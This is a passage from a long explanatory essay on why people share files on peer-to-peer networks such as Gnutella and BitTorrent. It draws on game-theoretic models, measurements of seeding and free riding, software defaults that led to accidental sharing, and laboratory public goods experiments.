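so the number of uploads per download has to stay below dv/c, which is 4.5 in this example. If everyone sends as many songs as they receive, the condition becomes d > c/v, essentially the same as for Ana and Ben.

Since Ana would tolerate up to 4.5 uploads per download, the circle can support some free riders. Ana can send a song to Ben and three free riders and earn 1 a round, or 10 over the ten rounds she can expect. If she stopped, she would get 5. With a fourth free rider, she would earn nothing and stop. Ben and Carla can each support three free riders too, so a circle of three can support nine. Those nine are 75% of the twelve users.

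The free riders have to be at the edges, where nobody in the circle depends on them. Suppose Dan takes songs from Ana and passes some on to Eve, who gives nothing. Dan would stop sharing with Eve, since Ana's supply doesn't depend on it. Everyone must also receive something, because a selfish user who only sent files would leave.

These numbers can match the overall rates of free riding on Gnutella. If all users download equally often and d is still 0.9, 85% free riding requires a song to be worth about 7.4 times the cost of sending it. The uneven load among sharers is harder to match. In the 2004 data, the top 1% of computers supplied almost half of the files. If they downloaded no more than the others did, they sent nearly 50 files for each one they received, and a song would have to be worth about 55 times the cost of sending it.

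The model also makes strong assumptions. Everyone sees what everyone else did in the previous round, everyone serves either all requests or none, and the pattern of who wants files from whom never changes. Jian and MacKie-Mason concede that the first two together are "clearly not very general". If Ana can see that a particular user is a free rider, she has no reason to keep serving that user along with everybody else.

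This result depends heavily on what people are assumed to see. If each person notices only whether their own song arrived, then when Ana stops giving, Ben stops one round later and Carla one round after him. Ana keeps receiving songs until Carla stops. In a circle of n people, someone who stops giving can keep receiving for n − 1 rounds, so the condition for sharing becomes dⁿ⁻¹ ≥ c/v. At the same values as before, sharing can last in a circle of 16 people but not in a circle of 17.

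Jian and MacKie-Mason also worked out a case with four users who know only about their own exchanges and can choose whom to serve. One of them, B, receives files from C and sends files to A and D, but can't tell which of the two indirectly keeps C supplied. In 19 of the 28 patterns consistent with everyone's self-interest, B would gain by cutting off D. In the other nine, B would eventually lose the supply from C. If all 28 are equally likely, B serves both A and D when the cost of uploading is low enough, which at d = 0.9 and v = 5 means below about 1.05. If B could see everything and had to serve both or neither, as in the first model, it would serve both at a cost of up to 2.25.

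Generalised reciprocity can sustain both sharing and free riding among selfish people. Jian and MacKie-Mason left open whether it is important enough to explain the sharing in large networks. Self-interested reciprocity probably isn't. A Gnutella user who refused to share with one person had little reason to think the loss would come back to them through hundreds of thousands of others whose requests changed every day. People may still share because they have benefited from other people's sharing, but then they are following a norm or a preference, as conditional cooperators do in experiments.

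### BitTorrent's exchange rule

BitTorrent has direct reciprocity built into its software. It splits a file into pieces, and the people who want that file, known as a swarm, download pieces from one another. If Ana and Ben each have pieces the other lacks, both have something to trade. They can trade many times in one session, because a 33-megabyte file contains more than 250 pieces of 128 kilobytes each.

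Each user's program measures how fast every partner is sending it data and uploads to the fastest ones, up to seven by default in the version that Jun and Ahamad studied. Every 30 seconds it also picks one extra partner to upload to, regardless of what that partner has sent, to find out whether someone faster is available. People usually call this rule tit for tat, but Jun and Ahamad point out two differences. A program may drop a cooperating partner when a faster one turns up, and free riders still get turns as the extra partner.

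BitTorrent's reciprocity rule is an incentive, so uploading during a download isn't evidence that people share without incentives. The incentive turned out to be weak, though. Jun and Ahamad ran the original BitTorrent program on computers in PlanetLab, a research network. They had 75 ordinary users and 75 free riders download the same 33-megabyte file, and capped the free riders' uploads at 4 kilobytes a second. The free riders finished in an average of 1,072 seconds and the ordinary users in 1,075, although the free riders uploaded only 3 megabytes each and the ordinary users 64.

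Jun and Ahamad then tested a stricter rule, under which a program never sends a partner more than one piece beyond what that partner has sent back. With 75 users following this rule, free riders' downloads took an average of 6,068 seconds, while the others' took 1,516. But when everyone followed the rule, downloads took 1,672 seconds on average, compared with 1,123 when everyone used the original program. Jun and Ahamad still preferred the stricter rule because they expected people using the original program to learn that they could benefit from free riding.

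In these tests everyone started at the same time, left when they finished and kept to one strategy throughout. Real users could be more cunning. Someone who has nearly finished a file knows that the last round is close, and reciprocity unravels when people know that. *P2P File-sharing Dilemma* describes a free-riding program called BitThief, which never uploads anything and makes up for it by asking for new partners much more often.

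BitTorrent users nevertheless seem to have cooperated more than Gnutella users. Andrade, Mowbray and colleagues (2005), in *Influences on Cooperation in BitTorrent Communities*, compared usage data from several BitTorrent communities and attributed the difference to the design of the protocol. The threat of slower downloads may have led users to share, even if it was weaker than people thought. Or they may have shared only because their software uploaded automatically.

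### Enforced ratios and new identities

The exchange rule stops working when a download is complete, because the user no longer needs anything from the swarm. Seeding, which means uploading after that point, also brings no later advantage. *Rarest First and Choke Algorithms Are Enough* explains that torrents, the sessions in which people exchange a particular file, are independent, so uploading in one doesn't help a user in another.

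Private BitTorrent communities, which require an account, often make up for this with their own rules. In *Public and private BitTorrent communities*, Meulpolder, D'Acunto and colleagues followed 508,269 computers in two public communities and three invitation-only private ones from September to December 2009.

| Community | Rule on uploading | Median time spent seeding | Seeders per downloader |
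|---|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay (public) | None | 1.8 hours | 2.6 |
| EZTV (public) | None | 4.7 hours | 6.6 |
| TVTorrents (private) | Earn credits by uploading, spend them on downloads | 17.9 hours | 104.5 |
| TorrentLeech (private) | Upload 40% of each file's size or seed for 24 hours | 16.8 hours | 25.4 |
| PolishTracker (private) | Upload 100% of each file's size or seed for 48 hours | 20.2 hours | 63.8 |

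In the private communities, more than 43% of users seeded for over a day. Within about two hours of a file's release on TVTorrents, almost all the data came from seeders, so the exchange rule between downloaders hardly mattered. Andrade and colleagues had found more cooperation where communities enforced a ratio of uploads to downloads. *Measurements analysis and modeling of private tracker sites*, which followed 15 sites for seven months, similarly reports that public sites suffered from free riding while private ones worked very well, and attributes the private sites' success to their enforced ratios.

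Members of invitation-only sites may have been more willing to share to begin with, and some had dedicated machines that served files around the clock. Meulpolder and colleagues therefore only conjecture that enforcement caused the extra seeding. The strictness of the rules made surprisingly little difference, since PolishTracker's members seeded only slightly longer than TorrentLeech's.

Much of this seeding probably transferred little data. Inside a closed community, every byte one member downloads is a byte another member uploads, so members can't all upload more than they download. With 100 seeders for each downloader, most seeders have nobody to upload to. Members who can't upload enough can keep their accounts by seeding for a fixed time instead.

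Penalties work only if people can't escape them by starting again. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Free-Riding Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System*, studied a Chinese network that an academic team built and ran. Maze gave users points for uploading and charged them points for downloading. The rewards encouraged people to upload, but some free riders took new identities, which is the whitewashing that Feldman and colleagues simulated. Invitations make whitewashing harder because a banned member has to persuade someone to let them back in.

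Members can also falsify their ratios. BitTorrent programs report their own upload totals to the tracker, the server that helps the members of a swarm find one another, and a modified program can report uploads that never happened. *Persistent BitTorrent Trackers* (2025) proposes cryptographic receipts so that a tracker can check these totals against what other users say they received.

Operators are still adding restrictions. In December 2025 YggTorrent, the largest French torrent community, limited ordinary users to five downloads a day, each after a 30-second wait. Users could pay €86 to avoid the limits for life. Van der Sar (2025), in *French Torrent Giant YggTorrent Faces User Revolt after Introducing Paid 'Turbo Mode'*, reports that the operators said they needed the limits to deter bots and "hit-and-run" downloads, in which people take a file and leave without seeding it. But the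 exemption rewards people for paying, and they can then leave without seeding as easily as before.

### Seeding without a reward

Seeding on public sites is the best evidence from BitTorrent of sharing without incentives. On The Pirate Bay in 2009, 20% of users didn't seed at all, 44% (including those 20%) seeded for less than an hour, and 13% seeded for over a day. In Meulpolder and colleagues' earlier data, from 2003–2004, 83% seeded for less than an hour. Unrewarded seeding therefore seems to have increased, perhaps because faster connections made it less of a nuisance.

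The 2009 figures probably overstate seeding somewhat. The researchers measured how long people seeded by repeatedly connecting to their computers, but they could not reach 47% of The Pirate Bay's users, for example because of firewalls. Such users are less able to upload and may have had less reason to stay.

A torrent needs few seeders to stay available. *Heterogeneous download times in bandwidth-homogeneous BitTorrent swarms* (2021) cites a finding that 70% of active swarms have fewer than ten members. Its own ten-day survey of the site Torlock found that even swarms of fewer than five people very often included a seeder. A swarm can sometimes do without a seeder if its downloaders hold all the pieces between them. Kaune, Cuevas Rumin and colleagues monitored over 46,000 torrents and observed that some continued to serve files with no seeders.

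Most torrents don't last. A text-character version of *The Matrix* was still available more than 12 years after its release, and Vice's *How ASCII Matrix survived 490 times longer than the average torrent* implies an average lifespan of about nine days. *The Fanimatrix*, a fan film, has lasted even longer. Its makers released it on BitTorrent on 28 September 2003 because they couldn't afford to host it, and Hackaday's *The oldest living torrent is 20 years old* (2023) reports that volunteers were still seeding it. These cases show that some people will seed for years without a reward, but the torrents are famous because such long survival is rare.

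Even so, new torrents keep appearing. *MagnetDB* (2025) catalogues 28.6 million torrents discovered between December 2018 and September 2024, and notes that researchers still know little about the people who supply them.

In November 2026, a Canadian writer who uses the pseudonym Jane explained why she had uploaded *Memory and Imagination*, a 1990s documentary about the Library of Congress. Inquisitr's *Canadian writer Jane uploads 'Memory and Imagination', The Verge reports* (2026) reports that she found only one publicly available DVD, in a library in Egypt, before she eventually obtained a copy, and that she feared the film would disappear. She wasn't repaying anyone in particular, and her stated motive is closer to altruism than to reciprocity. However, she is part of the private tracker community, where uploading can also earn credit.

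Reciprocity as a selfish strategy explains little of the seeding on public sites. A seeder has already finished downloading, the people who receive the file are mostly strangers, and none of them can reward or punish the seeder in the next torrent. Some seeders may feel indebted to the people who seeded for them, but researchers can't tell them apart from people who just left the program running by measuring seeding times.

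## Can bounded rationality explain the sharing?

People who share out of altruism or reciprocity know they are sharing and have decided to do so. Under bounded rationality, a person may share without having a reason. People have limited attention, knowledge and ability to calculate, so some never decide whether to share, some don't know what their software is doing, and some decide but choose badly.

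### Leaving the settings alone

Napster offered downloaded songs to other people by default, so users who did nothing were sharing. In the column *A question of give and take*, a Napster user describes noticing only by chance, a week after downloading a song, that somebody was copying it from their drive.

A default can reverse the outcome of the sharing game even if every user is selfish and careful. In the ten-user game, a user who shares loses 1. If changing the setting takes effort equivalent to losing 1.2, the outcome depends on how the program starts. With sharing off by default, a user who turns it on loses 2.2, so nobody shares. With sharing on by default, a user who turns it off gains 1 but loses 1.2, so all ten leave it on, and full sharing is the only Nash equilibrium. In practice, changing the setting takes effort only once, while the burden of sharing lasts as long as the person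 uses the program. Someone who thought about it would probably turn sharing off eventually, so defaults should work best on people who don't think about it.

Gnutella started with the opposite default. Users of its early programs had to take a deliberate step to share a file, according to Sydnor, Knight and Hollaar's 2006 report to the US Patent and Trademark Office, *Filesharing Programs and “Technological Features to Induce Users to Share”*. The 34% of computers that Adar and Huberman found sharing in August 2000 were running these programs. Some developers reportedly responded to that count by copying Napster's default, and by 2002 the Gnutella protocol required it. In May 2001, Saroiu and colleagues found at least 75% of Gnutella computers sharing. A smaller study that year found 68% of KaZaA and Morpheus users sharing, and those programs also shared downloads by default.

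If the new default caused the whole rise on Gnutella, about 41% of users never decided and just followed the default. The other 59% chose for themselves, and more than half of them chose to share. This estimate is shaky because the counts from before and after the change aren't strictly comparable. But even if it is right, inertia can't explain the 34% of users who shared when doing so took a deliberate step.

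In 2004, KaZaA's distributors told six US senators that disabling the default would "cripple" the network. They had a reason to exaggerate, since they were defending the feature, but they also knew their users better than outside researchers did.

BitTorrent programs upload automatically during a download, and few people replace them with programs that don't. In the Delft master's thesis *Sharing Incentives for Lazy Free-Riders in BitTorrent and the BarterCast Reputation System*, Ganga (2010) separates "die-hard" free riders, who will install modified software, from "lazy" ones, who follow the protocol and will only adjust their settings. Lazy free riders care which settings work best, as message boards are full of questions about it, but the answer is hard to work out. Ganga's model shows that BitTorrent gives some lazy free riders a reason to share and others none, and that sharing less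 can speed up a user's downloads or slow them down. Even a selfish person may therefore share more than is best for them.

### Sharing without knowing it

Sydnor and colleagues installed past and present versions of five programs (BearShare, eDonkey, KaZaA, LimeWire and Morpheus) on test computers. They described five features that could lead people to share files by accident:

- *Redistribution.* All five programs shared every downloaded file by default.
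- *Share-folder.* All five let users pick a different folder for their downloads without warning them that the program would share everything in it. In most cases this included the subfolders, so someone who picked "My Music" could end up sharing every CD they had ever copied to the computer.
- *Search wizard.* At least three programs searched the hard drive for folders containing music, pictures or documents and suggested sharing them. A 2005 version of BearShare selected the whole of "My Documents" unless the user unticked it.
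- *Partial uninstall.* At least four programs left a file behind when a user removed them. If anyone later reinstalled the same program, it shared the same folders as before. On a family computer, this could be a different person.
- *Coerced sharing.* Every program except KaZaA made it hard to stop sharing downloads and could give users the false impression that they had succeeded. In eDonkey, clicking "unshare" removed the green mark from the download folder, but the program went on sharing it.

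LimeWire's makers evidently knew about the risk. In 2001 and 2002, the program twice warned anyone who picked a new download folder that it would share the contents. Later versions dropped the warning.

Software that shares downloads by default only makes more copies of files already on the network. The search wizards and share-folder features could add whole collections from people's own CDs, so one careless click might supply thousands of songs.

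The Patent and Trademark Office had an interest in copyright enforcement because it advises the US government on intellectual property. The Supreme Court had recently ruled, in the Grokster case, that companies could be liable for encouraging infringement. Sydnor and colleagues asked whether distributors had tricked users into infringing copyright, and concluded that the question deserved further investigation, without judging any firm's intentions. They gave detailed evidence of what the software did, but didn't measure how many people it misled. In the foreword, the office's director, Jon Dudas, listed the extent of inadvertent sharing as an open question. He thought researchers might be able to estimate how many people were sharing a whole hard drive, but would find it much harder to count those unknowingly sharing downloads or music.

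Other people who spoke about accidental sharing also had something at stake. The distributors of Morpheus, BearShare and eDonkey told a Senate subcommittee in 2004 that the accidental release of private files was an "urban myth". Users sued by the record companies said they hadn't known they were sharing, but deliberate sharers might have said the same.

Some sharing was certainly accidental rather than generous. The House Committee on Government Reform's *File-Sharing Programs and Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2003) reports that staff investigators found people accidentally sharing highly personal information. Two years later, the Department of Homeland Security warned that government employees and contractors had repeatedly exposed sensitive or classified files.

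In *Usability and privacy*, Good and Krekelberg tested whether people could tell what KaZaA was sharing. They set up a copy of the program to share everything on a computer's hard drive, then gave 12 people a short lesson on file sharing and as much time as they wanted to find out which files it was sharing. All 12 spent more than ten hours a week at a computer, and ten had used file-sharing programs before. Only two got the right answer. Seven named only the program's standard shared folder, two thought it was sharing nothing, and one couldn't tell.

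Good and Krekelberg also looked for accidental sharing on the real network. Over 12 hours, they ran 443 searches for the file in which Outlook Express, a Microsoft email program, stores incoming mail. At least one copy turned up in 61% of the searches, and 156 people were offering their inboxes to strangers. They checked 20 of these people and found that 19 were sharing their other email files too. In *FTC Comments on P2P Filesharing and Privacy*, they add that a later search found almost 1,000 inboxes in a week, and that the users who answered their questions hadn't known they were sharing them.

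These figures aren't enough to calculate a rate of accidental sharing. KaZaA had about two million users online at any time, but the searches reached an unknown fraction of the network, and people who shared too much by accident may have exposed only music.

The test with 12 people suggests that ignorance only partly explains the sharing. Most of them underestimated how much the program was sharing, but only two thought it was sharing nothing. They had just had a lesson, so ordinary users may have known less. Such confusion explains why people share more than they intend better than it explains why they share at all.

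### Ignoring small losses

People may also know that sharing leaves them worse off and not care, because the loss is so small. Game theorists call this near-rational play. Players accept any choice that comes within a small amount of the best one, and an outcome is an equilibrium if nobody could gain more than that amount by switching. Christin, Grossklags and Chuang (2004), in *Near rationality and competitive equilibria in networked systems*, argue that these looser equilibria can bring models closer to how people behave. Feldman and Chuang suggest that such equilibria may predict behaviour better than perfect rationality does.

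In the earlier example, ten users each want two songs that cost 2 cents each to send. If all ten share, each spends 4 cents on uploads. If people ignore losses of up to 5 cents, all ten will keep sharing. Eight sharers would also continue, because each would spend exactly 5 cents. With seven sharers, each would have to spend nearly 6 cents, so one would stop, leaving even more work for the other six. The network can therefore settle with eight, nine or ten sharers, or with none.

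Bounded rationality allows sharing but doesn't predict it, and its conclusions depend on how large a loss people ignore. In the ten-user game, where a user always loses 1 by sharing, the library ends up empty if people ignore losses of up to 0.9. If they ignore losses of up to 1, all 1,024 patterns of sharing are equilibria. Nobody measured how large a loss Gnutella's users would ignore, so almost any number of sharers would fit the theory.

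### Choosing with error

Quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, replaces this fixed tolerance with probabilities. Players choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always, and they expect others to do the same.

In the most common version, the logit, the chance that a player picks an option is proportional to e (about 2.718) raised to the power of s times the option's payoff. The number s measures how sensitive people are to payoffs. Suppose that other people's sharing gives Ana a benefit of B and that sharing costs her c. She gets B − c if she shares and B if she doesn't, so her chance of sharing is

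e^(s(B − c)) ÷ (e^(s(B − c)) + e^(sB)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(sc))

B cancels out, so her chance of sharing doesn't depend on what anybody else does.

| Sensitivity × cost (sc) | Chance that a user shares |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 47.5% |
| 0.66 | 34% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.7% |

When sc is zero, each user shares with probability one half. As sensitivity grows, the chance of sharing falls towards zero and the outcome approaches the Nash equilibrium, in which nobody shares. But a large network would still have some sharers unless sensitivity were very high. Even when sc is 5, a network of 1,000 users would have about seven sharers at any time.

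Adar and Huberman's 34% corresponds to an sc of about 0.66. Any figure between 0 and 50% corresponds to some value of sc, so this match isn't evidence for the theory. It also doesn't distinguish error from kindness. If sharing costs 1 and users get no satisfaction from it, s must be 0.66. If they get satisfaction worth 0.5, the net cost is 0.5 and s must be 1.33. Laboratory experiments can separate error from kindness, because the experimenter sets the cost.

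The formula predicts that fewer than half of all users will share if sharing leaves them even slightly worse off. But in the Gnutella counts of 2001, 2002 and 2005, between 55% and 85% of computers were sharing. Random errors alone can't produce such a majority, though software that shares by default or users who enjoy giving could.

The 50% limit depends on how the modeller describes the choice. Golle and colleagues' model has three levels of sharing, and someone who chose among them at random would share something two times out of three. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved more generally that, without further assumptions about people's errors, the theory can fit any pattern of behaviour in any game. By contrast, *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games* holds that four basic assumptions about how people choose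 are enough to restrict the predictions strongly. For file sharing, the important assumption is that people choose the better option more often. If a misleading program makes them more likely to pick the worse one, the limit no longer holds.

The constant cost is also a simplification. If the sharers divide the work equally, as in the earlier model of generosity, each sends 1/x songs a day when a fraction x of users share, and the formula becomes

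x = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(a/x))

where a is s times the cost of sending one song. A network in which 34% of users share has an a of about 0.23, and it is stable. If a rises above about 0.28, the equation has no solution. With a at 0.3, for example, sharing drops from 34% to 29%, then to 26% and 24%, and keeps falling until almost nobody shares. A rise of about a quarter in the cost of sending a song would be enough to start this. Errors can therefore keep a library stocked only as long as they stay cheap.

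### Learning and rising costs

If sharing is a mistake, people should share less as they gain experience and as sharing becomes more expensive. In the constant-cost formula, learning and rising costs have the same effect because only the product of s and c matters. Doubling either s or c lowers sharing from 34% to 21%, and tripling either lowers it to 12%.

Sydnor and colleagues thought that users had learned to stop sharing. They cite studies in which the proportion of Gnutella users who shared nothing rose from 25% in 2001 to 42% in mid-2002 and 85% in 2004, although the programs shared downloads by default. (They call this a 500% plunge in sharing, but a drop from 75% to 15% is a fall of 80%.) During that time, record companies began suing uploaders, and universities, internet providers and public-interest groups published illustrated instructions for turning sharing off.

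But Zhao and colleagues estimated only 15% for 2005, and the counting methods differ too much to establish a trend. Even if users were learning, the totals might not show it, because the network was growing so fast that many users must have been beginners.

The increase in seeding on public BitTorrent sites between 2003–2004 and 2009 fits the learning account less well. If seeding were simply a mistake, several years of experience should have made it rarer, unless faster connections had made the mistake less of a burden.

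Even a clear drop after sharing became more burdensome would not show that people had been sharing by mistake, since a moderately generous person would also stop once the burden was too great. A better test is whether people share less as they gain experience, because someone who shares out of kindness has no mistake to correct. Another is to change the default so that a program no longer shares downloads automatically. A generous user who notices will turn sharing back on, but someone who was sharing by accident will not.

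### Long seeding and large libraries

Some sharing lasts too long or takes too much work to be a mistake. The two-choice formula allows at most a 50% chance of sharing. If people decided afresh every day at that rate, only about one in 16,000 would share for 14 days in a row. Yet volunteers were still seeding the fan film *The Fanimatrix* after 20 years.

But a forgotten setting can also last for weeks. In the standard BitTorrent program that Good and Krekelberg examined for their comments to the FTC, each file had its own window, and sharing stopped when the user closed it. A user might forget to close a window overnight, but seeding for months would have meant keeping it open or reopening it repeatedly. This argument is weaker for programs that resume seeding automatically.

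The size of a library also doesn't reliably show whether its owner meant to share it. The people with the largest libraries on Gnutella in August 2000 probably did, since the programs required a deliberate step to share files. A few years later, a search wizard could have quickly exposed thousands of files that their owner didn't mean to share.

Effort is better evidence that people share deliberately. Someone who tracks down a rare recording, copies it and creates a torrent for it has made several choices, and a careless user would be unlikely to make all of them. Redistribution defaults can't explain this effort, because they only spread files that somebody has already supplied. They can multiply its effect, though, since everyone who downloads the recording and leaves the settings alone becomes another source.

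## What do laboratory games show about contributing without incentives?

Counts of shared files don't show whether people shared out of kindness or just left a default setting on. In a laboratory, an experimenter can remove the default, fix the cost of giving and explain it to everyone. Economists usually do this with the public goods game, in which each player decides how many tokens, worth real money, to keep and how many to put in a common pot.

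### Four players and a common pot

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr gave each of four players 20 tokens. Each player chose how many to put in the pot and kept the rest. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever had put it there. A player who gives g tokens to a pot that ends up with G in total therefore finishes with

20 − g + 0.4G

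Giving a token costs a player 1 and returns 0.4, a net loss of 0.6, while the other three players gain 1.2 between them.

| Each of the other three gives | Payoff from giving 20 | Payoff from giving nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 20 | 32 | 44 |

In every row, giving nothing earns a player 12 tokens more than giving everything, so giving nothing is strictly dominant, just as not sharing is in the ten-user game. Yet if all four players give nothing, each finishes with 20 tokens, compared with 32 if they all give everything. Playing a known number of rounds, usually ten, doesn't change the prediction, because the reasoning that unravelled Ana and Ben's ten weeks of swapping also applies here.

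The game leaves out much that could explain sharing on Gnutella. Players know the payoffs, and all 44 people in the experiment by Fischbacher and colleagues correctly answered ten test questions about them before they began. Everyone has to enter a number, so there is no default. Players are anonymous. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) had people play at computers and never told them who else was in their group.

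The design can make mistakes look like generosity, though. The selfish choice is to give nothing, so a confused player can only err by giving too much, as Andreoni (1995) points out in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*.

### Contributions fall, then recover after a restart

People give a lot at first and less later. Fehr and Gächter describe a survey of 12 experiments in which players gave on average 40% to 60% of their tokens in the first rounds. In the last round, 73% of the 1,042 players gave nothing, and many of the others gave close to nothing.

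By the 1980s, economists had two main explanations for the decline. In the learning explanation, players start out confused and gradually discover that giving nothing pays best. In the strategic explanation, selfish players understand the game from the start but give in the early rounds to keep others giving, then stop as the end approaches.

In *Why Free Ride?*, Andreoni (1988) tested both accounts on 70 students in groups of five. Each student had 50 tokens a round for ten rounds. A token was worth one cent to a player who kept it, or half a cent to every member of the group if the player gave it. Thirty "Partners" stayed in the same group. Forty "Strangers" joined a new, randomly chosen group every round, so they had little to gain by encouraging anyone. Partners gave less than Strangers in every round, although on the strategic account they should have given more. Partners' contributions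 fell from 24.1 tokens to 5.8, and Strangers' fell from 25.4 to 12.2.

To test the learning account, he surprised half of the players after round ten by announcing ten more rounds. People who had learned that giving doesn't pay should have carried on as before. Instead, the Partners went back to almost exactly what they had given in round one, and were still giving nearly as much as in the early rounds when he stopped the game three rounds later. The Strangers' giving rose only from 9.9 tokens to 14.5, then fell to 5.3 by round 13.

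Only three groups of Partners took part in the restart, but Selten and Stoecker had already seen a similar rebound in a repeated two-person game, where it persisted even after 25 restarts. The gap between Partners and Strangers has been less consistent across experiments. *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (Houser and Kurzban, 2002) lists experiments in which regrouping players raised giving, lowered it or made no difference. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, Partners gave about twice as much as Strangers.

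*Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas* attributes the rebound in contributions after a restart to self-interest combined with mistaken beliefs about the payoffs, so the rebound need not come from kindness. A self-interested player who wrongly thinks that giving is profitable as long as others give too would start giving again with as much hope as a kind player.

### Kindness and confusion

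Andreoni tried to separate kindness from confusion with a game that gave players almost no way to be kind. In his 1995 experiment, 120 students played in groups of five that changed every round, with 60 tokens each and the same half-cent return. Forty played the ordinary game. Another forty were paid by their rank within the group, from 95 cents for the highest score down to 65 cents for the lowest. Giving nothing was still the best strategy, but the prize money was fixed, so giving couldn't make the group richer. He therefore attributed whatever these players gave to confusion. The last forty saw their rank but were paid in the ordinary way, to test whether the information alone made a difference.

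| Condition | Tokens given, round 1 | Tokens given, round 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 56% | 27% | 44% |
| Players see their rank | 46% | 9% | 23% |
| Players earn money by rank | 33% | 5% | 13% |

He counted the people who gave something rather than the tokens they gave. By that count, at least 43% of cooperation came from kindness and at least a third from confusion, and the rest could have come from either. He summarized the split as about half and half.

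The split between confusion and kindness is less clear when measured in tokens. Confusion accounts for about 28% of the tokens players gave in the ordinary game, and kindness for about 23%. The remaining half or so disappeared when players merely saw their rank, and the experiment can't show whether the ranking cleared up their confusion or made them less willing to be kind.

Confusion fell quickly over the first five rounds while kindness grew, perhaps because people who had worked out the game tried cooperating for a while. Kindness fell later. Andreoni suggested that the decline came less from learning than from "frustrated attempts at kindness".

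Houser and Kurzban had 32 students at the University of Arizona each knowingly play with three computers, while 20 others played in ordinary groups of four. Before each round, the lone players saw how much the computers would give, so nobody could hope to influence the computers. These players gave 28.6% of their tokens, although it helped no other player. The ordinary groups gave 52.8%, so confusion would account for 54% of the ordinary groups' giving.

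Houser and Kurzban also concluded that fading confusion could explain the whole decline in giving. Giving fell by 32 percentage points among people playing with computers, from 46% to 14%, and by only 11 points in the ordinary groups, from 62% to 51%. But there were only five ordinary groups, and they stayed unusually generous to the end. Houser and Kurzban note that some of the giving to computers may have come from a wish to save the experimenter money or avoid looking greedy, rather than from confusion.

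### People who give if others give

Fischbacher and colleagues asked more directly what people would do. Each player first chose an amount to give, then filled in a table of how much they would give if the others gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. In each group of four, one randomly chosen member gave according to their table and the other three gave their first choices, so every table entry could affect how much money the players earned. They played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

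Of the 44 students, 22 (50%) were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Only four of them matched the others exactly, and most gave somewhat less. Thirteen students (30%) wrote zero in every row. Six (14%) roughly matched the others up to half of the tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

Altruism and warm glow don't predict conditional cooperation. Each extra token does the others the same amount of good however much is already in the pot, so someone with either motive should write the same number in every row of the table, as Katuščák and Miklánek explain in the working paper *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*.

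Conditional cooperation could explain the decline. Suppose one player always gives nothing, while the other three start by giving 10 tokens and then match the average the rest of their group gave in the previous round. Those three each give 6.7 tokens in the second round, 4.4 in the third and 3.0 in the fourth. By round ten, each gives about a quarter of a token, although none has become less willing to cooperate. If all four had started at 10 and matched the others, they would have kept giving 10.

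This explanation assumes that people's willingness to match others doesn't change. When Fischbacher and colleagues asked players to fill in the table again afterwards, with no money at stake, their answers were almost identical. However, according to *The stability of conditional cooperation*, changes in what people expect of others can't fully explain the decline.

The example also implies that a group's outcome depends on who is in it. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) describes a large experiment in western Honduras that fits this idea. In it, 2,591 adults from 134 villages played ten rounds in fixed groups of five. The experimenters doubled the contributions and divided them equally, so each unit contributed returned 0.4 to every member, as in the Swiss game. Some groups settled on a lasting high level of giving and others on a low one, so a steadily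 falling average may hide groups that keep cooperating. But these players came from the same small villages, and strangers on Gnutella might find it harder to keep giving at a high level.

### Do the players understand the game?

Burton-Chellew and West argue that researchers have mistaken players' confusion for kindness. In their view, players mainly want to make money, start out wrong or unsure about how to do so, and learn from their earnings.

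*Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016) reports that people playing with computers fell into the same types as in earlier experiments, including people who gave more when the computers gave more. Since a computer has no welfare to care about, these people may have thought that matching others would earn them the most.

The speed at which contributions decline offers another test. If disappointed cooperators cause the decline, its speed should depend on who is in the group. If players learn from their earnings, contributions should fall faster when the rules make it easier to see from those earnings that giving loses money. Burton-Chellew and West compared 237 published games in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* and found that learning fitted the rates of decline best.

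Most experiments tell players both what the others gave and what they earned, so either could cause the decline in giving. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated the two kinds of information in a game with 616 people in Switzerland and found that the information about earnings drove the decline. In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, players learned to give less even when their partners were computers that gave random amounts, so no other person had let them down.

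Researchers who think that people really care about others have responded by making sure players understand the game. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told 45 Munich students that giving nothing would maximise their own income whatever the others did, and explained why. Another 48 read the standard instructions. Over ten rounds, the informed students gave an average of 7.5 of their 20 points and the others gave 9.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. About two-thirds of the informed students were conditional cooperators, compared with 60% of the others.

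This is good evidence that some people give knowingly, but weak evidence that confusion doesn't matter. The experiment was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 3.4 points, or 1.6 after adjusting for players' expectations and stated preferences. Confusion could therefore have caused a fifth of the giving without being detected. The explanation also didn't guarantee understanding, since the informed students still got about a fifth of the test questions wrong.

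Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, didn't let anyone start until they had answered every quiz question correctly. By the researchers' measure, only 2.5% to 4% of the players then misunderstood the game. Wang, Li and colleagues concluded that people give to other people because of social preferences, and that they may give to computers because they are following social norms.

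Two groups of critics responded within months. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed to another question in Wang and colleagues' second experiment, about whether a player's most profitable contribution in a single round depends on what the others give. It doesn't, but 74% got this wrong even after passing the quiz. Strømland and colleagues also cited an earlier study of 2,042 people in which about 40% failed a similar question after passing a quiz. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, objected that without a comparison group taking an easier quiz, nobody could tell what effect the stricter one had.

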